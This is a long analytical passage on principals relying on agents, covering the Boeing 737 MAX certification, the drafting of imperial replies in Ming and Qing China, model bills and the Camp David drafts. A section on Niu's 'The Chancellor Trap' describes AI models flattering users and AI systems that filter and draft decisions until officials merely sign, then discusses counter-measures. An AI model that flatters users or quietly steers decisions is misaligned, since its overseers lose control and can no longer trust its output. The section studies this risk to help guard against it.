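Most of the world's aviation authorities delegate in this way. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that even extensive delegation doesn't in itself compromise safety, as long as the regulator stays properly involved. The safety record supports this. Over the previous five years, about one in every 2.5 to 3 million airliner flights worldwide had ended in a fatal crash, and only one passenger had died in an accident on an American airline in more than ten years.

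In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Boeing's interests were only partly congruent with the FAA's. Boeing wanted planes that didn't crash, but it also wanted to finish the MAX quickly and cheaply to compete with Airbus. The FAA could therefore trust Boeing much more on some questions than on others.

A Boeing engineer with delegated authority could work on a design and then approve it for the FAA, according to *FAA again under fire over MAX certification process* (Dowling, 2021). Engineers who had doubts were supposed to try to settle them within Boeing before involving the FAA's experts. When Boeing surveyed its delegated employees in 2016, 39% of respondents said they felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

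### A change in the software

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which affected how the plane handled in some steep, fast turns. Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to correct this. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving a surface on the tail, without a command from the pilot. It relied on only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air.

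Boeing had a strong financial reason to downplay MCAS. In December 2011 it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA made pilots of the older 737 train in a simulator before flying the MAX. Southwest had 200 planes on firm order and an option on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In June 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". One of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA agreed to the plan.

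Seven months earlier, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. At least four of Boeing's delegated employees knew about this test. The rules didn't require them to tell the FAA, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them did.

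In March 2016 Boeing made its MCAS software more powerful. Test flights had shown that the plane behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed, so the company extended the software to those conditions. Within hours of approving the change, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. The official who approved the removal later told investigators that nobody had mentioned the change to the software (Insurance Journal, 2020). It is unclear whether Boeing coordinated the two steps. The request would have been easier to defend for the original MCAS, which would seldom have activated on a passenger flight.

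Boeing didn't reanalyse how the more powerful system might fail. That June, one of its delegated employees raised concerns about what faulty sensor readings could do, but Boeing's test pilots and other colleagues discounted those concerns. The FAA didn't hear about the concerns either.

### What the FAA saw

The FAA at first had its own staff review the safety documents on MCAS, but later delegated the review to Boeing's unit. The international reviewers believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

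Boeing sent the FAA its formal risk assessment only a few months before certification, too late to influence the design. FAA managers said this timing was not unusual, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*. The FAA also received only a summary of the hazard analysis, which left out important assumptions, and some documents still described MCAS as it was before the change.

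Boeing had to show that a "hazardous" failure of MCAS had a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million. It multiplied the probability that the system would fail by a 1 in 1,000 probability that the plane would be in the relevant flight conditions, so a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 met the requirement. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing test flights and should not have been used in this calculation.

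The FAA's flight-test staff knew that MCAS now worked in a wider range of conditions, but its certification engineers didn't fully understand the system. Boeing's briefings mentioned the change but played it down, according to Gates's *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform after Boeing 737* (2021). The FAA first reviewed MCAS in detail in January 2019, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020).

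On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta caused the MAX's MCAS software to push the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought to raise it. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The same plane had developed the same problem the day before, when a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew which switches to use. On 10 March 2019, another false sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa, which crashed and killed all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

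Before the first crash, most pilots didn't know that MCAS existed, so they couldn't have raised the sort of "fire alarm" that Congress relies on.

### Capture by interest

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of capture, the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and have it designed and run for their own benefit. A firm can gain a lot from a favourable rule, so it is willing to offer politicians votes and money in return. The cost to each member of the public is usually too small to be worth organising against. One of his examples was weight limits on trucks, which suited the railways because trucks competed with them for freight.

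FAA managers seem to have favoured Boeing. They overruled their own specialists on lightning protection for another Boeing plane, the 787. They also accepted the company's argument that a modern system for alerting pilots to faults would be too expensive to install on the MAX. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43% of those who replied thought the agency delegated too much to industry, and 49% didn't believe it would act on safety concerns.

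Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But staff working for the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee also found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA, in this case during simulator tests of pilots' reaction times that the FAA ran while deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

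A wish to please Boeing doesn't explain the approval of MCAS very well. The officials who let Boeing take MCAS out of the manual didn't know how the company had changed it, so they didn't know what they were granting. That wish could still help explain why the FAA delegated so much and asked so few questions.

### Dependence on information

A regulator can also end up serving a firm without wanting to. After the crashes, the FAA said that its certification process "relies on receiving complete, candid information from manufacturers" (AIN, 2020). Boeing therefore had a near-monopoly on information about MCAS. The FAA apparently didn't know about the 2012 simulator test, so it couldn't treat Boeing's silence as an admission.

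Too much information can have a similar effect, as the law professor Wendy Wagner argued in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). When American agencies write rules, they have to consider what people send them, and firms have little reason to keep their submissions short or clear. Officials and public-interest groups run out of time and money to read them, so the firms have more and more of the discussion to themselves.

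Wagner was writing about rulemaking, but her argument fits the MAX fairly well. Certification produced a great many long documents. Many were revisions of papers on the previous 737, and the description of MCAS was scattered among them, so an FAA engineer would have had to piece it together from several files. There is no good evidence that Boeing scattered it deliberately. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA reject such fragmented descriptions. Wagner likewise wanted to give firms a reason to make their submissions easier to use.

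These two problems need different remedies. Twice as many engineers would have helped the FAA cope with the paperwork, but it still wouldn't have had the simulator result.

### Plain error

The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. According to AJOT, two Republican committee leaders had said much the same about the FAA in 2020, adding that the decisions rested on assumptions that needed to be reexamined.

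Some of those assumptions were decades old. FAA guidance that pilots would react within three seconds dated from a time when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Boeing had also carried over its assumptions about pilots from earlier planes without properly considering the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time.

Boeing's managers didn't understand MCAS either. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the 2016 change without knowing that the software relied on one sensor, that it could switch on repeatedly or that a test pilot had described a failure as catastrophic. He said he had relied on his engineers. His approval was a rubber stamp, even though he worked inside the company that was supposed to have the knowledge. The crashes also cost Boeing far more than simulator training would have, so its managers probably didn't know how dangerous the system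 was.

But Boeing's 2013 plan to play down MCAS was deliberate. Error explains Boeing's design better than it explains why the FAA failed to catch the problem. The FAA seems to have missed it mainly because it depended on Boeing for information, and Boeing's financial reasons for saying little made this worse.

### What it takes to prove capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), thought scholars were too quick to call a regulator captured when it did something an industry liked. They thought anyone making the charge should say what the public interest required and show that policy had moved away from it towards what the industry wanted. They also wanted evidence that the industry intended this shift and acted in a way that could plausibly have caused it. Since they define capture as consistent or repeated, a single bad decision isn't enough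 to show it.

The MAX case easily meets part of this standard. Hardly anyone disputes that the public interest required pilots to know about MCAS, and the 2013 minutes show that Boeing wanted to avoid attention that could lead to more training. One plane's certification does not easily establish a repeated pattern, although the dispute over the 787 adds some evidence. "Captured" also may not be the right word for a regulator when the firm withheld information from it.

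Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where regulation still helps but less than it should. Given how rarely airliners crash, the FAA is at most a case of weak capture.

### Delegation after the crashes

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act kept delegation but made manufacturers disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that act without a pilot's command. The FAA must now approve the individual manufacturers' employees who act for it, and must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind critical new design features before delegating their approval.

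The law also allows larger fines for putting pressure on delegated employees, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Boeing had recently paid $1.21 million to settle two cases involving such pressure, far less than it could have owed Southwest. An expert panel required by the law found that Boeing had reorganised its unit in a way that made interference harder, but thought managers could still retaliate, for example through decisions about pay (FAA, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*).

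Boeing has since regained another delegated task, the final check that each finished plane is fit to fly. The FAA took this over for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025 the FAA and Boeing did the checks in alternate weeks, and their findings were similar. In July 2026 the FAA said Boeing could again do all the checks on both types (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The FAA says its inspectors will now have more time to look for defects earlier in production.

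The comparison is useful evidence, but Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA would be checking similar planes the following week. The comparison also tested only whether the inspectors could judge finished planes. The fault in MCAS was in its design, so even a perfectly built MAX would have had it.

In October 2026 the FAA cleared the MAX 10, the largest version of the plane, after extensive safety reviews and thousands of hours of test flights, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General lists two of the 14 recommendations in its 2021 report as still open. One is to update the rule that lets a manufacturer certify a new version of an old plane mainly by examining what has changed.

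## Chinese emperors and the officials who drafted their replies

Weber thought absolute rulers were the least able to control their officials. Chinese emperors had about as much formal authority as anyone has ever held, and they governed largely by answering written reports. Under the Ming dynasty (1368–1644), officials drafted most of the answers. Qing emperors (1644–1912) kept this system but also had individual officials write to them in secret.

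### Draft replies under the Ming

In 1380 the first Ming emperor, Hongwu, abolished the post of chancellor and took charge of the six ministries himself. He wanted his senior offices to balance one another so that none could dominate, according to *Outer Court, Inner Palace and Censors*, a Chinese study of Ming government. He also held three audiences a day, which none of his successors kept up. But they still had to handle the chancellor's former paperwork, so they turned to secretaries and eunuchs for help, according to Macmillan's *Problems with the Imperial Institution*.

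An official with something to report or request sent the emperor a memorial. One of the grand secretaries, scholars who ranked well below the ministers, read it and attached a slip with a proposed reply. The emperor could approve the draft or write his own answer, and the reply became his order once it was written in red ink. Often he answered only a few memorials himself, and palace eunuchs copied out the other drafts in red on his behalf.

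Approving a draft took a few seconds, but rejecting it meant reading the memorial and writing a better reply. An emperor who was tired, bored or still a child could approve nearly everything, and the government would carry on.

Drafting replies didn't necessarily give officials power. The Qing kept the system for routine business, and Harvard's *Imperial Rescript Draft YZ 4.8.25* (2021) explains that drafters could often copy a standard reply from an office manual. The shortest reply meant "as recommended". For a death sentence, drafters might offer the emperor a choice between immediate execution and review by a special tribunal. Beatrice Bartlett's *Monarchs and Ministers* (1991) found that the drafting instructions covered thousands of details and left little room for independent action. The officials who wrote the manuals had settled much of the routine business before the drafter or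 the emperor saw it.

The eunuchs who held the red brush were also rivals to the drafters. Hongwu put up an iron plaque threatening to behead any eunuch who interfered in government. But Wang Bo-han (2011), in *Studies of Directorate of Ceremonial in the Late Ming Dynasty*, writes that one of the palace's 24 eunuch offices could interfere because of its duties. Wu (1960), in *On the Reform of the Cabinet System*, writes that eunuchs usurped the old chancellor's authority as early as the two reigns between 1424 and 1435.

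An emperor who stayed away from court could still control it. The Jiajing emperor (reigned 1521–1566) rarely held audiences but made the big decisions on appointments and punishments alone. Wang Jian's *Secret Memorials and the Change in the Jiajing Emperor's Way of Governing* (2007) links this to his heavy use of secret memorials. His senior grand secretaries needed his favour. You Shu-chun's *From Yang Tinghe to Yan Song* (2006) describes them as both a buffer between him and the officials and his means of intervening in the bureaucracy. Their colleagues fought so hard for the top post that the Grand Secretariat was no longer much use for coordination.

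The historian David Robinson points out that ministers, lesser officials and other educated men wrote most of the surviving records of Ming emperors. These men competed with eunuchs for influence and wanted emperors to take their advice, so their complaints about idle emperors and scheming eunuchs should be discounted somewhat.

### The Wanli emperor's refusal

The Wanli emperor came to the throne as a child in 1572, and his senior grand secretary, Zhang Juzheng, ran the government for the next ten years. The emperor took Zhang's word that rivals' accusations against Zhang were lies. After Zhang died, the emperor took another grand secretary's word that they were true and began signing reversals of Zhang's policies one by one, according to Samurai Archives, a history wiki that draws on Ray Huang's book *1587, a Year of No Significance*.

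As an adult, the Wanli emperor tried to make his third son his heir, while his officials insisted on the eldest. The quarrel lasted more than fifteen years. He stopped answering memorials and refused to approve appointments, accept resignations or take part in rituals. In 1601 he gave in and named the eldest son, but he kept neglecting government business for the rest of his reign.

He got so little from refusing because, if he died without naming an heir, custom favoured the eldest son. The officials wanted that outcome, so they could wait. When he refused to approve appointments, the posts stayed empty. His ministers managed a good deal without him, but they couldn't appoint new officials, and by the end of his reign the palace was badly short of staff. Refusing to sign could damage the government, but it gave him no way to make his officials accept the heir he preferred.

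He had more success when he sent eunuchs to act for him. According to EBSCO's biography, they collected taxes and supervised mines in the provinces, which often brought them into conflict with local officials. He had also long been hostile to the Donglin movement, a group of strict Confucian critics who tried to place their supporters in key posts. But the historian Dardess recounts that the movement appeared to have triumphed soon after he died in 1620.

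### Secret reports to the Qing emperors

From around the 1690s, trusted officials sent the Qing emperors palace memorials, sealed reports that bypassed the Grand Secretariat. The emperor wrote his answer on the report and sent it back. Harvard's *Palace Memorial XF 10.9.17* (2021) describes the memorials as a secret channel for urgent or sensitive matters and for personal dealings between the emperor and senior officials. Earlier, under the Ming, the Jiajing emperor had also used secret memorials, and Ma Zimu's *The Inner-Court Route of Documents in the Late Ming and Early Qing* (2025) found that they were spreading again in the last Ming reign, from 1628 to 1644.

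The Yongzheng emperor (reigned 1722–1735) was an especially keen correspondent. Some of his replies run to several pages, and Bartlett compares them to stream-of-consciousness letters. Because the reports were secret, an official who left out a famine or a theft couldn't be sure whether a colleague would tell the emperor about it.

Yongzheng also questioned officials about one another. In the 1720s he heard that Qing Yuan, who ran the Huai customs station, had a bad reputation. He repeatedly asked the official Zhang Dayou about him, and Zhang insisted that Qing Yuan was honest and that merchants were happy with him. A second official, Zhang Kai, also praised Qing Yuan, so the emperor left him in his post. In 1726 Qing Yuan's successor accused him of many kinds of misconduct, and the emperor concluded that Zhang Dayou and Zhang Kai had lied to protect Qing Yuan.

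The successor may have had his own reasons to blame his predecessor, but there was other evidence. A month earlier, the official in charge of the waterways had reported that a former local administrator, whose accounts were 8,000 ounces of silver short, had moved eleven packets of silver by night. Qing Yuan's servants had seized five of them.

A second informant helps only if his report doesn't depend on the first one's. Suppose the emperor thinks a customs chief is as likely to be corrupt as honest. Everyone speaks well of an honest chief, and each official has a 30% chance of covering up for a corrupt one. One good report lowers the probability of corruption from 50% to 23%. A second, independent one lowers it to 8%. If the second official just repeats what the first said, the probability stays at 23%, although the emperor may feel much surer than before.

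### The sorcery scare of 1768

The reports can also agree because everyone knows what the emperor wants to hear. In 1768 a rumour spread that sorcerers were stealing people's souls by cutting off the ends of men's queues, the braids Chinese men had to wear to show submission to the Qing. Philip Kuhn's *Soulstealers* (1990) reconstructs what followed. The Qianlong emperor (1735–1796) feared sedition and pressed his officials hard to find the culprits. They arrested dozens of people, many of them wandering monks and beggars, and tortured them. The China Project's *The Emperor investigates soulstealing* (2020) calls the affair a hoax gone wrong.

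Reports now came in from several provinces with confessions obtained by torture. Officials in each province risked looking lazy or disloyal if they reported that there were no sorcerers, so the emperor would keep reading about sorcerers no matter how many reports he compared. The confessions proved unreliable when senior officials questioned the prisoners again, and the emperor ended the hunt that autumn.

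The emperor may still have benefited from the campaign. Jeremiah Jenne, in China Books Review's *Philip Kuhn* (2024), writes that his real target was the bureaucracy, which he suspected of being too comfortable to notice a political crisis. The publisher's summary on Goodreads gives a more cautious version of Kuhn's view, that the campaign, whatever its purpose, gave the emperor an excellent chance to reassert his control over top officials. Either way, the secret channel hadn't given him enough confidence in what his officials told him.

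### The Grand Council

As more officials gained the right to send palace memorials, the emperors needed help with those too, and they relied on the Grand Council, a small group of ministers inside the palace. Yongzheng often sent a memorial back with his decision on it and kept no copy in the capital, so his assistants found ways to keep track of his decisions. Under Qianlong, the assistants made the procedures much more regular, and the emperor's replies were usually short and routine. Before long the councillors and their clerks were reading palace memorials, summarising them and proposing answers, much as the grand secretaries had done under the Ming.

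The council was secretive about its work. Bartlett found that the published statutes had no entry on it until 1818, decades after it had become central to government. An office it supervised could also gloss or suppress documents when preparing official histories of military campaigns for publication.

Historians disagree about how far this weakened the emperors. *The Grand Council of the Ch'ing dynasty* (1985) describes an efficient, autocratic institution that worked under the emperors' direct supervision and helped them expand their powers. Bartlett attributes more real authority to the councillors. Both views can be right if the council let the emperor get more done while making more of the choices itself, like the excellent official in Aghion and Tirole's model. Duindam, who compares royal courts in Europe and Asia, sees a general tendency for rulers' agents to become interest groups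 that obstruct the ruler's personal power.

### *The Chancellor Trap*

In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) applies this history to AI. Niu thinks people who worry about AI suddenly seizing power may overlook a quieter way of losing control. If AI systems choose which documents an official sees, rank them and draft the decision, the official may keep signing while the systems largely determine the outcome. Niu takes one mechanism from each of three dynasties.

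| Dynasty | What happened | Niu's modern comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Qin (221–206 BC) | The chancellor Zhao Gao showed the court a deer, called it a horse and prosecuted officials who disagreed | AI models trained on people's ratings, which learn to tell users what they like to hear |
| Tang (618–907) | Eunuchs who carried urgent papers came to decide which ones the emperor saw first | Search systems that pick the documents an AI model reads before it answers |
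| Ming (1368–1644) | The grand secretaries' draft became the decision unless the emperor made the effort to replace it | Fluent AI drafts that take much longer to check than to accept |

The Qin comparison is the weakest. Zhao Gao frightened officials into agreeing with him, and he was the adviser. A flattering AI model agrees with the user, who is the principal. The hunt of 1768 is a closer match, because officials found the sorcerers their emperor was looking for. The historian Sima Qian, whom Niu quotes, also wrote that Zhao Gao set his test because he wanted to revolt. That makes it the preparation for a coup, which is the kind of danger Niu thinks gets too much attention. (Sima Qian was writing about a century later, under the dynasty that replaced the Qin.)

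It's hard to tell how much of the Tang eunuchs' power came from handling papers, because they also commanded the palace armies from the late eighth century. They put several emperors on the throne and killed at least one. Niu's example of a famine report that arrives after the emperor has approved a military campaign is hypothetical.

The Ming comparison is much better, since drafting was the grand secretaries' main source of power. But Niu relies on a passage attributed to the dynasty's official history, in which the emperor approves whatever the secretaries propose. That doesn't describe Jiajing, or Wanli after 1582, and it leaves out the eunuchs. In all three of Niu's examples, intermediaries gained power. Yongzheng, who bypassed them for a while, would have been a useful fourth example.

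### Fewer failures or hidden failures

Niu also looked for signs of the trap in data from ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024, comparing a United Nations index with the AI Incident Database. The index scores from 0 to 1 how far governments have moved their services online. The database collects publicly known AI failures and controversies, mostly from the press. For every 0.1 that a country's score rose, its chance of having at least one recorded incident the next year fell by about 10 percentage points.

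The estimate is very uncertain. With only ten countries, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about 1. A second method gave a clearer result, but it could use only the six countries that had some years with incidents and some without. The UN publishes its index every two years, so the 80 observations contain only about four separate readings per country. The analysis compares each country with itself over time, so it doesn't show that more capable states have fewer recorded failures than less capable ones.

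Niu found no clear link between online services and the number of incidents per million people. Niu says this result applies only where an incident had been recorded, but it rests on the same 80 observations, which must include years with no incidents. Niu also takes the result as a sign that digital government affects whether failures become public rather than how many occur. But the database includes private companies' failures, such as crashes of self-driving cars, and it isn't obvious how online government services would keep those out of the news.

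Even a solid link could mean either that a government prevents failures or that it hides them, and Niu accepts that the data can't distinguish between the two. If one country has ten failures and the public hears of five, while another has five and the public hears of all of them, the database has five entries for each.

Niu argues that hiding is a real possibility, citing two scandals in highly digital states. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm that treated dual nationality as a sign of childcare benefit fraud, and Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically sent welfare recipients debt notices that were often wrong. Robodebt doesn't fit the argument very well, because recipients and journalists were complaining loudly by early 2017. Ministers had been alerted to the problem but kept the scheme going until late 2019.

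A better test would count failures without waiting for complaints. Auditors could check a random sample of automated decisions every year, as in police-patrol oversight. If the error rate stayed the same while public reports fell, governments would probably be hiding failures, or at least making them harder to notice. If both fell, the systems would probably be getting better.

### Niu's four counter-measures

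Niu's first proposal is that AI systems record what they leave out. With a legal analysis, for example, a system would list the documents it found but ranked too low to use, the passages it cut for length, and the reason in each case. A minister who suspects that her officials have dropped the best option would want such a list. But someone has to read it, and these records could overwhelm an understaffed regulator as easily as a manufacturer's paperwork could. Auditors could instead look for patterns across many lists, such as a system regularly leaving out one kind of precedent.

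The second is to make approval slower when the stakes are high. Before signing, the official would have to ask for more evidence, inspect the sources or write down reasons. Niu expects competing companies to avoid such delays, so governments would have to require the delays through regulation or purchasing rules. Writing down reasons may not help much, since the experienced Danish councillors became more biased when they had to justify their answers.

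Niu's third proposal is to separate the people who improve a system's scores from those who decide whether it is safe to release. The second group would need the power to block a release and a public record of having used it. Niu's example is an American health programme whose algorithm used the cost of past care to measure how ill patients were. The algorithm gave sicker Black patients too low a priority, and hardly anyone noticed until outside researchers examined it. The Qing emperor faced a similar problem in 1768, when the officials hunting for sorcerers also reported how many they had found.

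The last proposal is to pair every important AI draft with a critique and have someone record which prevailed and why. This comes closest to Yongzheng's method and has the same weakness. If the same model writes both the draft and the critique, or if two models were trained on much the same data, the critic may miss whatever the drafter missed. The official would then be in the same position as Yongzheng after asking both Zhang Dayou and Zhang Kai about the customs chief.

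## Who writes the first draft of laws, treaties and resolutions

The Ming grand secretaries wrote drafts for the emperor alone, who could approve them or write his own reply. Laws and treaties need the consent of many people, most of whom can propose changes first. The right to amend reduces the advantage of writing the first draft but doesn't eliminate it, because people rarely have time to contest more than a small part of a long text.

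Suppose nine countries are negotiating a fishing treaty and one of them writes the sixty-clause draft. Clause 2 defines a fishing vessel as a boat longer than 15 metres. The drafter's own fleet consists mostly of 12-metre boats, so the treaty's limits will barely affect it. The other delegates spend the first week arguing about the catch quotas in clause 14, although those quotas apply only to vessels that meet the definition in clause 2. If the draft has no clause on inspections at sea, the treaty won't have one either unless someone thinks to add it.

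A delegate who has time to contest only five clauses of a sixty-clause draft leaves the other fifty-five as the drafter wrote them. Negotiators usually treat the lack of objection as agreement, even though nobody voted for those clauses. Some bodies formalize this as a silence procedure, in which the drafter circulates a text with a deadline and the text stands unless someone objects in time.

To change a clause, a delegate has to notice the problem, write better wording and win over other countries, which may want something in return. The drafter doesn't have to do any of this, and can put in a few clauses just to trade them away later. This is true whether a lobbyist, a diplomat or an AI system wrote the draft.

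### Dividing a sum among three

The drafter in the fishing example gains because the other delegates lack time. But *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) shows that whoever proposes first has an advantage even if everyone understands the proposal perfectly.

Suppose three legislators have to divide $90 million by majority vote. A lottery picks one of them to propose a division, which the others can only accept or reject (a closed rule). If it fails, the lottery picks a proposer again. Before any draw, each legislator can expect an average of $30 million, because all three are in the same position. A legislator will therefore accept $30 million now rather than risk another draw. The proposer needs only one other vote, so she offers one colleague $30 million and the other nothing, and keeps $60 million, two thirds of the total.

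She can keep more if the legislators are impatient. If money loses a tenth of its value to them with each round of delay, her colleague will accept $27 million and she can keep $63 million. In general, she keeps 1 − δ/3 of the total, where δ (delta) is what a dollar in the next round is worth today. In a larger legislature she has to buy more votes, but each is cheaper, and she still keeps at least half. Unlike the Oregon school officials, she doesn't need a reversion as bad as closed schools, because her colleague accepts knowing that the next proposer might leave him out.

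An open rule allows amendments. After one of the three legislators proposes a division, a lottery picks one of the other two, who can either call a vote on it or offer a different division. In that case, the legislators choose between the two versions, and the winning version goes through the same process. If the lottery picks the colleague the first proposer left out, he will offer a division that leaves the other colleague's share unchanged and gives the first proposer nothing. She also has to give her chosen partner enough that he would rather call a vote than offer his own division.

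If delay costs nothing, she now has to offer her partner $36 million, which leaves $54 million for her. But there is an even chance that the other colleague amends the proposal before any vote, so on average she gets $36 million. Allowing amendments cuts her expected gain over an equal share from $30 million to $6 million.

Baron and Ferejohn's model of bargaining under an open rule, which allows amendments, may overstate how well amendments work. Britz and Gersbach reworked the model in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining* and found longer delays and less equal divisions than Baron and Ferejohn had predicted. In a laboratory test, Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) found that divisions were more equal under an open rule than under a closed rule, which bars amendments, but agreement took longer. The proposer got more than the partners under both rules.

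The laboratory subjects were dividing money, so they could see at once who had lost out, but someone reading a 26-page bill on lawsuits may not notice anything to amend.

### Bills copied from a model

American companies, industry groups and think tanks write model bills, which state legislators can introduce under their own names. In 2019 USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published a two-year investigation of this practice. The newspapers used software to compare nearly a million bills from all fifty states and Congress with known model texts, and found at least 10,000 bills, introduced over eight years, that legislators had copied almost entirely. More than 2,100 became law.

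That is only about one bill in a hundred. But the software looked for matching text, so it missed bills that reworded an idea from a model bill. In a separate analysis, the Center found tens of thousands of bills that shared identical phrases, although some of those phrases may be standard legal wording. About a fifth of the copied bills passed. Knowing whether copying helped would require comparing that rate with the success rate of similar bills that legislators wrote themselves.

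The title of one model bill, the Asbestos Transparency Act, gives no hint that the bill delays lawsuits by people with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. They must claim from a compensation trust before they can sue a company. The claim can take months, and many patients die within a year of diagnosis. The bill came from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an industry-supported group that brings companies together with mostly conservative legislators. Legislators introduced it in at least 32 states, and it became law in 12.

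The Colorado senator who introduced the bill said he hadn't written it and relied on "my experts" to explain it. One of them, a lawyer, co-chaired the ALEC task force on civil justice and was a paid consultant to an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby. The senator said he hadn't known about the lawyer's tie to the Chamber. So people with an interest in the bill had written it and supplied the expert who explained it to legislators.

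Some sponsors know even less about their bills. Thomas Murt, a Republican in Pennsylvania's lower house, put his name to 72 copied bills, more than any other state legislator. He was the main sponsor of only one, a ban on smoking in workplaces. For the rest he relied on short memos from colleagues, which summarised each bill but left out its text and author. When reporters showed him the list, he said he would reconsider two of the bills. Reporters also interviewed more than fifty sponsors of copied bills. Half knew they had used a model, while twenty said they didn't know where the bill came from or claimed to have written at least part of it.

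Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, a political scientist who has studied ALEC, found that less experienced legislators are more likely to use model bills. He told reporters that new members know they are conservative and favour business, but don't know how to turn those views into legislation. ALEC approaches them when they are first elected and keeps in touch through yearly events. He thought progressive groups had done less well because they hadn't invested in such relationships.

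Copying a model bill can be sensible. Some model bills make it easier for soldiers to vote or increase the penalties for human trafficking, and a legislator with little staff may get a better law by borrowing one. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a legislator whose aims are close to the drafter's loses little by signing a bill without reading it. Murt's reaction suggests that some legislators overestimate how close those aims are.

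### The American draft at Camp David

In September 1978, President Jimmy Carter brought Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, to his retreat at Camp David to negotiate peace. Israel had occupied Egypt's Sinai peninsula, the West Bank and Gaza since the 1967 war. Unlike the state legislators, the two leaders had advisers who would examine every line of a draft.

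Sadat arrived at Camp David with his own draft. According to the State Department's *Draft Summary of Meetings* and its historians' notes, Begin compared the draft to terms a victor dictates to a defeated enemy, and Carter had to talk him out of asking Sadat to withdraw it. The Israelis discussed writing a counter-document, partly for publicity, according to records from the Center for Israel Education. After two days of bitter meetings, Carter told both leaders that the Americans would write a text.

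Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, had devised this method, called the single negotiating text. Simmons traces its history in *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text*. A mediator writes one draft and asks each side what is wrong with it. He revises it and asks again, and when he can't improve it further, he asks both sides to accept or reject it. Neither side has to accept its opponent's draft, and criticising a mediator's text is easier than announcing a concession.

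Carter also knew what concessions Sadat was prepared to make, which a mediator usually has to guess. Sadat had privately given him three typed pages of them, so Carter could ask Egypt for more than Sadat's harsh public draft suggested.

Harold Saunders, the assistant secretary of state, wrote the first American text, *A Framework for Peace in the Middle East Agreed at Camp David*, on 9 September. The table compares it with ibiblio's copy of the next day's version (1978) and with the signed agreement, the United Nations' *Framework for Peace in the Middle East* (1978). All three versions are based on UN Resolution 242 of 1967.

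| Subject | 9 September | 10 September | Signed on 17 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim rule in the West Bank and Gaza | An elected authority replaces Israel's military government for up to five years | The same | The same |
| Taking territory by war | "Inadmissible", as one principle of Resolution 242 | The same | No such phrase, but Resolution 242 applies "in all its parts" |
| Israeli settlements | No new ones, and no expansion, during negotiations | A blank space for wording | No clause |
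| Jerusalem | Undivided, with details to follow | The same, with a city council | No clause |
| Legal disputes over the agreement | The International Court of Justice decides | The same, if direct talks fail | No mention of the court |

Both sides removed or blocked a good deal of wording. Begin objected at length to the word "inadmissibility" because it implied that Israel had to give back the territory it had captured. In the signed text, both sides accepted in full a resolution that contains this principle, so Egypt could still cite it. On Jerusalem, the leaders stated their positions in separate letters (Sadat, Begin and Carter, 1978, *President Sadat to President Carter*).

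The Americans kept the basic structure, including the interim authority and the plan to settle the future of the West Bank and Gaza later. They also kept, almost unchanged, a clause inviting the United States to talks on carrying out the agreement. Carter told Sadat that the West Bank's borders, the final status of the Palestinians and the status of Jerusalem would have to wait. Sadat's delegation wanted more on these subjects, but he tightly controlled what his advisers contributed, according to the Center for Israel Education.

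The Americans could also choose who saw a draft first. They gave theirs to the Israelis on 10 September and discussed it with them until three in the morning. Sadat received a version that already included some Israeli changes. His foreign minister's team saw it as a retreat from earlier American positions, so the Egyptians had to work to get back what the Israelis had just removed.

On 12 September Carter sketched an agreement on the Sinai on a yellow pad in about half an hour. Sadat saw the draft first and asked for only two changes. Much of the resulting text, *Draft Framework for a Settlement in Sinai Prepared by President Carter*, survives in the signed agreement, including the limit of one Egyptian division near the Suez Canal and the line to which Israel would first withdraw.

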